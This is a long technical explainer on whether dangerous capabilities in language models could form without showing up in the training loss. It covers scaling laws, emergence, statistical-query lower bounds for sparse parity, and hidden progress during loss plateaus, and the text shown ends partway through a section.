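# Can Dangerous AI Capabilities Appear Without Warning in the Training Loss?

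## What it means for a skill to be invisible to the loss

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. After training on trillions of tokens, models can also translate, write programs and answer exam questions, although nobody wrote those skills into the objective. People in AI safety use the term "dangerous capabilities" for skills that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. Developers would like to know before or during training whether a model will have such capabilities.

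During training, developers follow the loss, the model's prediction error, more closely than any other number. It falls smoothly, and they can forecast it fairly well. Skills develop less smoothly and predictably. People disagree about whether a dangerous skill could form with no trace in the loss, partly because they mean quite different things by "no trace".

### The loss and its scaling law

Suppose a model gave probability p to the token that came next. Its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, one that gave the token 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

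L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". An average of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven. The aggregate loss is this average over a whole body of text. The task loss is the same average over only the examples that need one skill.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final losses with one formula:

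L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly 6ND.

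The original constants were somewhat off because the fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a published plot and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The standard error on B was 1,293, more than half its value. With these constants, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which the two penalties make up only 0.16. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, lowers the loss by only about 0.05 nats, to about 1.92.

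Forecasts of this kind can work well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after the run began, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a good fit to small runs does not guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula gets worse as the gap between the fitted runs and the target grows. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The flatness of the curve must account for some of this, because where tenfold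 compute lowers the loss by only a twentieth of a nat, a slight difference in predicted loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute.

### From loss to test score

Loss-based forecasting means predicting what a model will be able to do from its measured or extrapolated loss. A low loss is not dangerous in itself, so forecasters need a second step, predicting a test score from the loss.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, carried out both steps. They trained 16 small models, using about 1% of the compute of two target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of eight multiple-choice tests they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss, here the error on the text of the right answer. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy:

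Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

With k negative, b is the score of a model with very high loss, which is close to guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest, and the magnitude of k sets how steep the change is. The chained forecast came within 2 points of the true accuracy on four of the eight tests and missed by about 4 points on average across all eight. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without the loss, gave an average miss of more than 30 points.

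In that study, Bhagia and colleagues scored each question by checking which answer's full text had the lowest loss. They avoided the more familiar format, in which the model picks a letter, because models cannot handle it until they have several billion parameters. With that format, their small models would have shown almost no ability on the same questions.

The second step is also generally less dependable than these results suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or rose suddenly.

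### Emergence, and three ways to be sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design and about eight times the compute, then scored above chance, so GPT-3's flat results had been poor evidence of how models trained with more compute would perform.

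Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against size or compute, so each point was a different finished model. A skill can also appear suddenly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed small models of the open Pythia family through their checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order, though larger models jumped earlier on average and some of the smaller ones never did. If someone trains only one model of each size, a jump in scores from one size to the next could therefore be partly luck.

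The remaining axis is across generations of models, where the data, architecture and training method may all change along with the size. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute than either scored above chance. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe is of little use here, because new data change its constants, including E, and losses measured on different bodies of text are not comparable.

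### Four senses of "invisible"

In the weakest sense, a skill is invisible when the test score is flat but the probability of right answers is rising. Wei and colleagues checked for this on six tasks that LaMDA had seemed to acquire suddenly. On all six, the task loss was falling while the score was flat, so the score was masking improvement in the small models. For mathematics, trivia and programming tests on which small models score near chance, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces accuracy with the loss on the right answer, which stays predictive. Because such a skill shows up in the task loss even when the score is flat, some researchers regard emergence as an artefact of the metric, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

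Still, a falling task loss gives less warning than it seems to. Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss also fell on the wrong answers, and the losses on right and wrong answers separated only around the size at which accuracy rose. They attributed the shared decline to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, so some of the early improvement had nothing to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

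A skill can also be invisible because so few tokens depend on it that its task loss can fall, even abruptly, without noticeably changing the aggregate loss. If one token in 100,000 calls for the skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 nats to 0, the aggregate loss falls by 0.00005 nats, a thousandth of the drop from tenfold compute in the example above. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models can have the same average loss with the errors spread differently over the tokens, and that this could go with different skills. Developers can look for such changes by measuring the task loss separately, but only for skills that someone has thought of and written examples for, such as exploiting software.

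It is more troubling when the task loss itself stays flat while the weights move steadily towards the skill. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed this for sparse parity, a puzzle about whether an odd or even number of a few unknown bits is set. The network made continual progress that was "invisible to loss and error metrics", then abruptly solved the puzzle. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found something similar in early checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model. After a billion training tokens, the model already had an internal structure that it needed for copying repeated text, but it could not yet copy. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, it could. To catch a skill at this stage, someone has to look inside the network and know what to look for.

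In the strongest sense, a skill is invisible if no efficient test, meaning one that finishes in a feasible amount of time, could reveal that it is approaching, even with full access to the weights. Every such test would give the same result for a checkpoint on the verge of the skill and one nowhere near it. Sparse parity, as Barak and colleagues describe it, is not invisible in this sense, because training gradually strengthens the solution in the weights, where a test could detect it. Experiments alone could not establish this kind of invisibility, since researchers who find no signal may have used the wrong test. The claim needs a mathematical argument that also covers the efficient tests nobody has tried.

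### How small a change counts as measurable

"Flat" also depends on how precise the measurement is. On a test of n yes/no questions, a guesser scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To stand out from luck, a model should beat 50% by about two standard deviations, or 1/√n, so detecting an advantage of ε over chance takes about 1/ε² questions.

With 1,000 questions the threshold is 3.2 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably detect smaller gains. Lowering the threshold to one point takes 10,000 questions, and lowering it to a tenth of a point takes a million. Reliable detection of gains that small takes even more questions, because a model whose true advantage equals the threshold will exceed it only about half the time. If a skill grew steadily from chance to 2 points above it, the 1,000-question test would probably show a plateau, a stretch of training with no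 visible improvement.

On tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing, such as writing a working program, the number of attempts limits how low a success rate a test can detect. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will most likely show no success in 1,000, and a result of zero in 1,000 rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.3%. OpenAI met this problem when it forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was very accurate for most groups of problems. But very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so the method covered only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, and left out those on which a skill might have appeared from nothing.

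### Four views

Researchers disagree about how much the loss hides real skills. One view, from learning theory, is that skills invisible to the loss provably exist, with sparse parity as the standard example. A second is that skills do affect the loss on the few tokens that need them, but averaging over all the other tokens hides the effect. A third is that the aggregate loss is a good guide to skills. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, and in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* runs of every size and training strategy fall on a single curve from loss to skill. Other researchers accept that the loss misses things and use other measurements, such as internal structure. In small models, this gave Howe a median of 975 training steps' warning of a copying skill, compared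 with 50 for the best rule based on the loss.

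## The theoretical case: statistical queries and the parity problem

A model's loss is an average over examples, and so is the gradient, the list of slopes (one per weight) that training uses to reduce the loss. If a skill barely affected any such average until the model had learned all of it, training would be slow to find the skill, and a developer who watched only averages would see no sign that it was coming. Learning theorists have proved that some mathematical puzzles have this property.

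### Learning from averages alone

In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) looked for learning methods that could cope with mislabelled data. A method that relies on a few particular examples fails if their labels are wrong, while one that uses only averages over large samples can correct for the errors. Kearns therefore described a learner that sees no individual examples and can only query averages.

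In this model a hidden target function f gives each input x a label y = f(x), and the inputs come from a fixed distribution. A statistical query consists of a function q(x, y), with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The learner gets back a number v such that

|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ

where E means the average over all inputs. One query might ask how often the first bit is set while the label is positive. Any v within τ of the true average is a valid answer, even the least helpful one. Answering a query from real data takes roughly 1/τ² examples, for the same reason that small gains on a test take many questions to detect. Kearns counts a learner as efficient only if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Without the condition on τ, a single very precise answer could carry an enormous amount of information.

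Measuring a loss is a statistical query. The function q is the rescaled error on one example, and the size of the test set determines the tolerance. Limits on what statistical queries can reveal therefore apply to an observer who sees only the loss, as well as to the learner.

For most problems, restricting the learner to averages makes little difference. Kearns found that practically every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parity, was also learnable from statistical queries.

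### A puzzle without partial credit

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n random bits, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of bits are set at k hidden positions. The learner has to find the positions. It helps to write a set bit as −1 and an unset bit as +1, because the parity of a set S of positions is then simply a product:

χ_S(x) = the product of the bits xᵢ for i in S

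This is +1 if an even number of the bits are set and −1 if an odd number are.

In a three-bit example, the label is the parity of bits 1 and 2. A learner that guesses bits 1 and 3 has one of the two bits right.

| Bits (0 or 1) | True label (bits 1, 2) | Guess (bits 1, 3) | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | even | yes |
| 001 | even | odd | no |
| 010 | odd | even | no |
| 011 | odd | odd | yes |
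| 100 | odd | odd | yes |
| 101 | odd | even | no |
| 110 | even | odd | no |
| 111 | even | even | yes |

The guess agrees with the label on exactly half of the inputs. The parities of any two different sets S and T also agree on exactly half. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T cancels the positions they share and leaves the parity of the positions in only one set. That parity is +1 as often as −1, so E[χ_S χ_T] = 0. In a puzzle with six hidden positions, a guess with five right is 50% accurate, the same as a guess with none right. As Barak and colleagues note, the accuracy of a guess does not show which of its positions are correct unless all of them are.

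### The lower bound, step by step

The proof that this makes parity hard to learn from averages is short. It begins by separating the part of a query that involves the label. Since y is either +1 or −1, any query has the form

q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y

where a(x) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey of the field, credits this decomposition to Bshouty and Feldman. The average of a(x) is the same whichever set is hidden. An answer can therefore help only through c_S = E[b(x)χ_S(x)], the correlation between b and the hidden parity.

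Next comes a limit on how many parities b can correlate with. Subtract from b its component along every parity, and square what is left. A square cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(b − Σ c_T χ_T)²] = E[b²] − Σ c_T²

The sum runs over all candidate sets T, and the cross terms vanish because different parities are uncorrelated. Since b lies between −1 and 1, E[b²] is at most 1. So any query's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with it.

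Now suppose the learner gets the answer E[a] to every query. This is valid for every hidden set whose correlation with b is no larger than τ, which is all but 1/τ² of them at most. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions from n, so to single out the right one the learner needs at least

(C(n, k) − 1)·τ² queries.

Requiring only 55% accuracy hardly makes the task easier. A predictor h with values ±1 is right with probability 1/2 + c/2, where c is its correlation with the hidden parity. The same sum of squares applies to h, so it can reach 55% accuracy (c = 0.1) on at most 100 of the candidates. A learner that must guarantee 55% accuracy therefore still has to rule out all but at most 100 candidates.

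For n = 100 and k = 6 there are 1,192,052,400 candidates. A label carries at most one bit of information, so about 30 examples are enough in principle to identify the right one, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. With 40 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is about one in a thousand. Yet a learner restricted to queries with a tolerance of 0.01 needs at least some 119,000 of them. The gap widens quickly with k:

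| Hidden positions out of 100 | Candidates | Examples enough in principle | Queries needed at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | about 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | about 22 | 392 |
| 6 | 1.19 billion | about 30 | 119,000 |
| 8 | 186 billion | about 37 | 18.6 million |
| 10 | 17.3 trillion | about 44 | 1.7 billion |

A finer tolerance lowers the number of queries but raises the number of examples behind each answer by the same factor. If every answer uses fresh data, the two effects cancel and the total remains about C(n, k) examples, here more than a billion. The difficulty comes mainly from how rarely a query correlates with the hidden set, rather than from the unhelpful answers. If someone picks the set at random, a given query has at most about one chance in 119,000 of correlating with it by more than τ, and a thousand queries together have less than a 1% chance.

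The same reasoning extends to other problems through a quantity called the statistical query dimension. Reyzin defines it as the largest number d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d. Blum, Furst and others proved in 1994 that learning such a class takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. For parities over any subset of n bits, d is 2ⁿ. Small decision trees, simple logical formulas and finite automata also have large dimensions, so they are hard to learn in the same way, but the proof in each case works by finding many different parities inside the class.

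Unlike most hardness results in computer science, this one does not rest on an unproven assumption. Kearns proved the original version by showing that, for parities over any subset of n bits, the true answer to a query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across the possible targets. The learner fails because the answers give it too little information, however fast its computer is.

### Why gradient training looks like asking queries

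The gradient used to train a neural network consists of averages, although the network learns from examples and nothing explicitly restricts it to averages. For each weight, the gradient contains the average, over the data, of how much the error on each example changes when that weight changes. Each average is the exact answer to a statistical query. In practice, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) estimates it from a small batch of examples, which adds sampling error, and the computer rounds the result. A network with p weights trained for T steps therefore makes about T·p noisy queries.

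*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise condition under which statistical queries can simulate SGD. Let T be the number of training steps, p the number of parameters, b the batch size and ρ the precision of the gradient. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), then T·p statistical queries with tolerance ρ/8 can learn whatever SGD learns, up to an extra error δ. Under this condition, every lower bound on statistical queries also applies to SGD.

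Counting queries gives a weak bound for large networks, though, because a network with a million weights makes a million queries in its first step, well over the 119,000 in the example. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a better argument that treats all the components of the gradient together. It analyzes how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights would change if the hidden function were different.

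Take the squared loss ½(f_w(x) − y)², where f_w is the network with weights w. Its average gradient is

E[f_w ∇f_w] − E[y ∇f_w]

where ∇f_w lists how the network's output changes with each weight. The first term does not involve the labels. The second consists of the correlations between the hidden parity and each component of ∇f_w. For each component, the squared correlations with all candidate parities add up to no more than its own mean square, exactly as in the proof above. Add up the components, and the total over all candidates is at most G², an upper limit on the mean squared length of ∇f_w. Dividing by the number of candidates |H| gives

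Var ≤ G² / |H|

where Var is the variance of the gradient across the possible targets. The bound holds for any architecture, and the number of weights matters only through G. It also holds for common classification losses.

With n = 100 and k = 6, the gradients for two hidden sets typically differ by about G/34,500. This difference is the signal that training has to detect. Early in training, the sampling noise from a batch of b examples is about G/√b, so the noise in the gradient as a whole would shrink to the size of the signal only with a billion examples in the batch. A smaller batch may be enough if the signal is concentrated in a few weights, and training can accumulate a faint signal over many steps. If the hidden set can be any subset of the 100 bits, the signal shrinks to about G/10¹⁵, which is below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In their tests, Shalev-Shwartz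 and colleagues saw no progress beyond guessing in reasonable time once the strings reached about 30 bits.

The bound holds on average over targets, for weights chosen without knowledge of the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from the random choice of the hidden set. A single parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits, can be easy for a suitably designed network. The theorem therefore implies that a skill is hard to find when nothing in the network or the data favours it over a vast number of equally plausible alternatives, not that any one skill is hard in itself.

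Training can come close to this query count. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the requirement of order nᵏ queries translates into order nᵏ⁻¹ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reaches this limit with a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component. Sparse parity is therefore hard but possible to learn with gradient training, at least when k is small.

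The recent work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, uses bounds of the same type. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, restate a theorem by Kim and Suzuki for parities in which k grows in proportion to n. It covers any differentiable model whose gradients are not too large, including transformers. A learner that requests polynomially many gradients, each with a small error, can end up with a squared error close to 1, the same as if it always answered 0. As in Kearns's model, the small errors in the gradients can be the worst possible ones for the learner.

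### From slow learning to a flat loss

A lower bound on learning time does not determine the shape of the loss curve. A learner that needed a million steps could in principle make a millionth of the total improvement at each step, giving observers ample warning. The claim that the loss stays flat also depends on the fact that nearly correct guesses do not lower the loss.

Suppose a network outputs f(x) and the label is χ_S(x). Write f = c·χ_S + g, where c is the correlation of the output with the right parity and g is everything else in the output. The mean squared error is then

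E[(f − χ_S)²] = (1 − c)² + E[g²]

An output of 0 on every input gives an error of 1. Outputting the parity of a set with five of the six positions right gives c = 0 and E[g²] = 1, for an error of 2, which is worse than always outputting 0. The loss can fall below 1 only if the output is positively correlated with the exact parity. The loss has fallen by at most 0.02 when c reaches 0.01, and by at most 0.0002 when c is 0.0001, a drop that the tests developers normally run would miss.

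The loss stays flat as long as c is tiny. How long that lasts, and how quickly c then grows, depends on the network. The bound on the gradient implies that c grows slowly at first in most cases, because the early gradients contain so little information about S, but it does not imply that c must later rise sharply. Barak and colleagues saw long plateaus with almost all the network designs they trained on sparse parity, but in two of them the error seemed to fall steadily from the start. A plateau can also occur without any hidden progress. A program that tried the 1.19 billion sets one after another would have a perfectly flat loss until it reached the right one.

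Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved directly that the loss stays flat for a close relative of parity. Their target is sin(u·x), where x is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve and u is a hidden direction of length √d. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary SGD with a small step size and one fresh example per step. For large enough d, the loss almost certainly stays within an exponentially small distance of its starting value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The formula gives about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000 and more than 10²⁰ for d = 100,000, so the guarantee is strong only in high dimensions.

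The proof tracks the weights during training. While they point in directions unrelated to u, the average gradient is almost zero, so each update consists mostly of noise from a single example. The weights then move at random, and a random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u. That overlap is too small to produce a useful gradient, so the weights keep moving at random. This proves that the loss stays flat under standard SGD, with no worst-case noise added. But the network also learns nothing during that time, so the theorem doesn't show a sudden success after the flat loss.

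The most extreme version of the theory is the least worrying for safety, because a skill that no feasible amount of training will uncover is not a danger from training. The troubling skills are hard enough to leave the loss flat for a long time but easy enough for a large training run to reach eventually. Sparse parity with a small k is such a case. For n = 100 and k = 6, learning it takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, or about ten billion, far fewer than the number of tokens in a large language model's training data.

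The theory limits only what a learner can get from the data, so an observer who can inspect the weights may still find a partial solution in them while c is tiny.

### Methods that the bound does not cover

Without noise in the labels, parity is easy for a method that works with individual examples. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. An example with bits x₁, …, xₙ and label ℓ, all written as 0 or 1, then gives the equation

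s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ = ℓ (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that only odd or even matters. A little over n random examples normally give enough independent equations, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time, solves them. For n = 100 this takes about a million elementary operations and works for every k. It succeeds because it combines particular examples exactly, which no statistical query can do.

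Label noise ruins the method. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

1/2 + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

With 10% of the labels wrong and 50 equations added together, the advantage over a coin flip is about seven in a million. Their algorithm avoids this by taking far more examples than necessary and searching for sums of only a few equations. It runs in time 2^O(n/log n), which is somewhat faster than trying all 2ⁿ parities but still impractical for long strings. It also gave the first proof that some problems can be learned from noisy labels but not from statistical queries, so a method can tolerate noise without fitting Kearns's model.

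Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for learning parity with noise, and some cryptographic schemes depend on this being true. For the sparse version, Barak and colleagues cite the conjecture that the running time must grow roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, even if very few labels are wrong. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) still assumes this. If the conjecture is right, a little noise makes the problem hard for every method, including those that look at individual examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) uses a different assumption, that learning with errors (recovering a hidden vector from slightly wrong linear equations) is hard enough, to show that functions of a few hidden variables are hard for any efficient learner. The result does not extend to uniformly random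 inputs, which the parity problem here uses, and the paper leaves that case open.

SGD can also go beyond the statistical query model if its gradients are precise enough. Abbe and colleagues proved that when bρ is below 1/8, where b is the batch size and ρ is the gradient precision, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient method that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. The average of a yes-or-no query over b examples must be a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is small enough, rounding recovers the exact count. The learner can then count how many examples in the batch start with a certain string of bits, extend the string until only one example fits, and read off the rest of that example. A batch of 1,000 requires precision finer than 1/8,000, and 32-bit arithmetic is much finer than that. A similar result holds for training that uses the same m examples at every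 step, with m in place of b.

So there is no general theorem that SGD cannot learn parities quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes the same point about the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The bound is strong evidence that parities are hard to learn, but with the right algorithm the gradients on a list of random inputs can be enough to reconstruct the parity. These proofs are unlikely to describe ordinary training, though, because their networks are in effect computers built out of neurons so that SGD will run a chosen program. Barzilai and Shamir call one of these networks "highly synthetic", and there is no reason to think that a standard network would become such a computer during training.

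Barzilai and Shamir raise the more practical concern that the query model can be too pessimistic about standard methods. In one of their examples, the label equals one unknown bit out of d. If the answers to queries are whole vectors, as gradients are, and their errors can be adversarial, then finding the bit requires either a number of queries or a precision that grows polynomially with d. Yet SGD on a simple two-layer network finds it in about log d steps, because real sampling noise is not adversarial. A lower bound on queries is therefore good evidence about SGD, but it cannot replace a proof about SGD or an experiment. In the case of parity, experiments agree with the bound.

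Reusing data also helps. Many lower bounds for SGD assume that each example appears once, but real training often repeats data. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studied two-layer networks trained with two consecutive gradient steps on each example. With d inputs, these networks learned almost all the relevant directions of the target in about d·log d steps. Training that uses each example once can need far more, such as around d³ steps when the target's simplest usable correlation is of fourth order. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is a billion steps instead of roughly 7,000.

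Sparse parities are among the exceptions that Arnaboldi and colleagues list, and the first step of the lower-bound proof suggests why. After one step on an example, the weights depend on its label y, so the second gradient involves y² and higher powers. For most targets, these powers contain new information about the hidden directions. A parity label is always +1 or −1, so its powers are always either 1 or y and add no information.

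Small changes to the data help with parity much more than extra passes do. The bounds above assume that each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 three times out of four, so that its average is 0.5, and let k be 6 again. The label's correlation with a bit in the hidden set is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, because the bit times itself is 1 and only the other five bits remain. For a bit outside the set, the correlation is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. One query per bit with a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to tell the two apart, so 100 queries are enough to find the hidden set, compared with at least 119,000 when the bits are balanced. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes the same kind of effect in transformers and shows that a single-layer transformer can solve a parity problem with unbalanced bits.

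Including intermediate steps in the training data also removes the difficulty. A parity of 64 bits can be computed as a tree of small parities, in which the bits combine in pairs, then the results combine in pairs, and so on for six levels. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn the whole function from polynomially many examples if the training text spells out these intermediate results. They then hide the results level by level during training, until the transformer gives the final answer directly. At test time, this transformer has no more information than one trained on bare questions and answers, so the network could already represent the solution without the written steps. Similarly, for the parity of all the bits in a string, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the string's length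 if the transformer must answer directly, but only linearly if it writes out the steps.

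## What changes inside a network while the loss is flat

The lower bounds for parity don't establish what happens in the weights during a plateau. Barak and colleagues ran a large set of experiments on sparse parity and found strong evidence that the network approaches the answer gradually, in a way that doesn't show up in the loss. If the network instead searched blindly until it hit on the answer, nothing inside it would give any warning.

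### Ordinary networks can learn sparse parity

The experiments covered 15 network configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, networks made of a single neuron with a wave-shaped response, and a network that multiplies several weighted sums together. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four hidden positions. The experiments also used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three ways of drawing the starting weights and three loss functions.

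For every combination, with at least one of four step sizes, SGD reached 100% accuracy on a test of 8,192 strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Five of 25 is a low threshold, but almost all runs succeeded when the batches were large enough. Three other designs, including a small transformer, worked only with batches of 16 or more.

The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical query limit. This pattern held only for small problems. The exponent increased on longer strings, so the step counts cannot safely be extrapolated to much larger problems.

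In most designs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The two designs without a plateau were wide networks of polynomial neurons. Their error fell faster with wider networks and larger batches.

### Evidence against a lucky search

If training were a blind search, with every guess having the same small chance of success, about 7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time, or some 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials. Some were very slow, but none finished in much less than the median time.

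The starting weights largely determined when a run would finish. When the researchers trained repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random examples, the runs finished at similar times. If training were a blind search driven by the randomness of the examples, the times would have been scattered.

Adding neurons also did not speed up learning as much as it would if the network were searching for the answer. A thousand independent searches should find the answer about a thousand times sooner than one. When the researchers varied the width of a network from one neuron to three million, the learning time levelled off beyond a modest width. The main benefit of width was fewer extremely slow runs.

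The networks also don't seem to be using Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy. On 50-bit strings with three hidden positions, networks found the positions even when the researchers flipped 49% of the training labels.

### A faint signal from the first step

The explanation that Barak and colleagues give is that the gradient favours the hidden positions slightly from the very beginning. A five-bit puzzle shows how this works. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and let the label y be the product of bits 1 and 2. The network is a single neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. All its weights start at 1, so it is active when most of the bits are +1. Training lowers the loss −y × output, which rewards outputs that agree with the label. The average push on weight i is then

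push on wᵢ = E[y · xᵢ · active(x)]

where active(x) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not.

For weight 1, y·x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ times itself is 1. When most bits are +1, any given bit is more likely to be +1 than −1, so the average is positive. Over the 32 possible strings, it is 3/16. For weight 3, which is irrelevant, y·x₃ is the product of three different bits, and the average is −1/16. One exact gradient step therefore raises the two relevant weights by three units and lowers the three irrelevant ones by one unit. After this step, the neuron's weights already show which bits are relevant, although a single neuron of this kind cannot represent the parity.

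In general, the push on a relevant weight is the correlation between the neuron's activity and the parity of the other k − 1 hidden bits, while the push on an irrelevant weight is the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, and for a majority vote they shrink as the parity gets larger. The difference in size between the two is called the Fourier gap. For a neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, the same count as in the theory of statistical queries.

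With 101 bits and four hidden positions, the exact formulas give a push of about 0.0004 on each relevant weight and about 0.00001 on each irrelevant one. A single example moves a weight by a whole unit about half the time, in an essentially random direction. Averaging that noise down to the size of the push on a relevant weight takes around three million examples. Over t steps, the random moves partly cancel, so their total grows like √t, while the small pushes add up and grow like t, so the pushes eventually outweigh the noise.

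The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. It shows that a two-layer network learns the parity when its starting weights are all +1 or −1 and the first batch contains on the order of nᵏ examples, enough to reveal the hidden positions in a single step. In the experiments, training also worked with other starting weights and with one example at a time. To account for part of this difference, the researchers computed exact gradients for short strings and often found gaps of similar size with other random starting weights. For a neuron with a sine-wave response, the gap grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

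### Why the end is sudden

A faint, steady push explains why learning is slow, but by itself it would produce steady improvement. To show where the jump comes from, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that splits the input into k blocks, each containing one hidden position. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums together.

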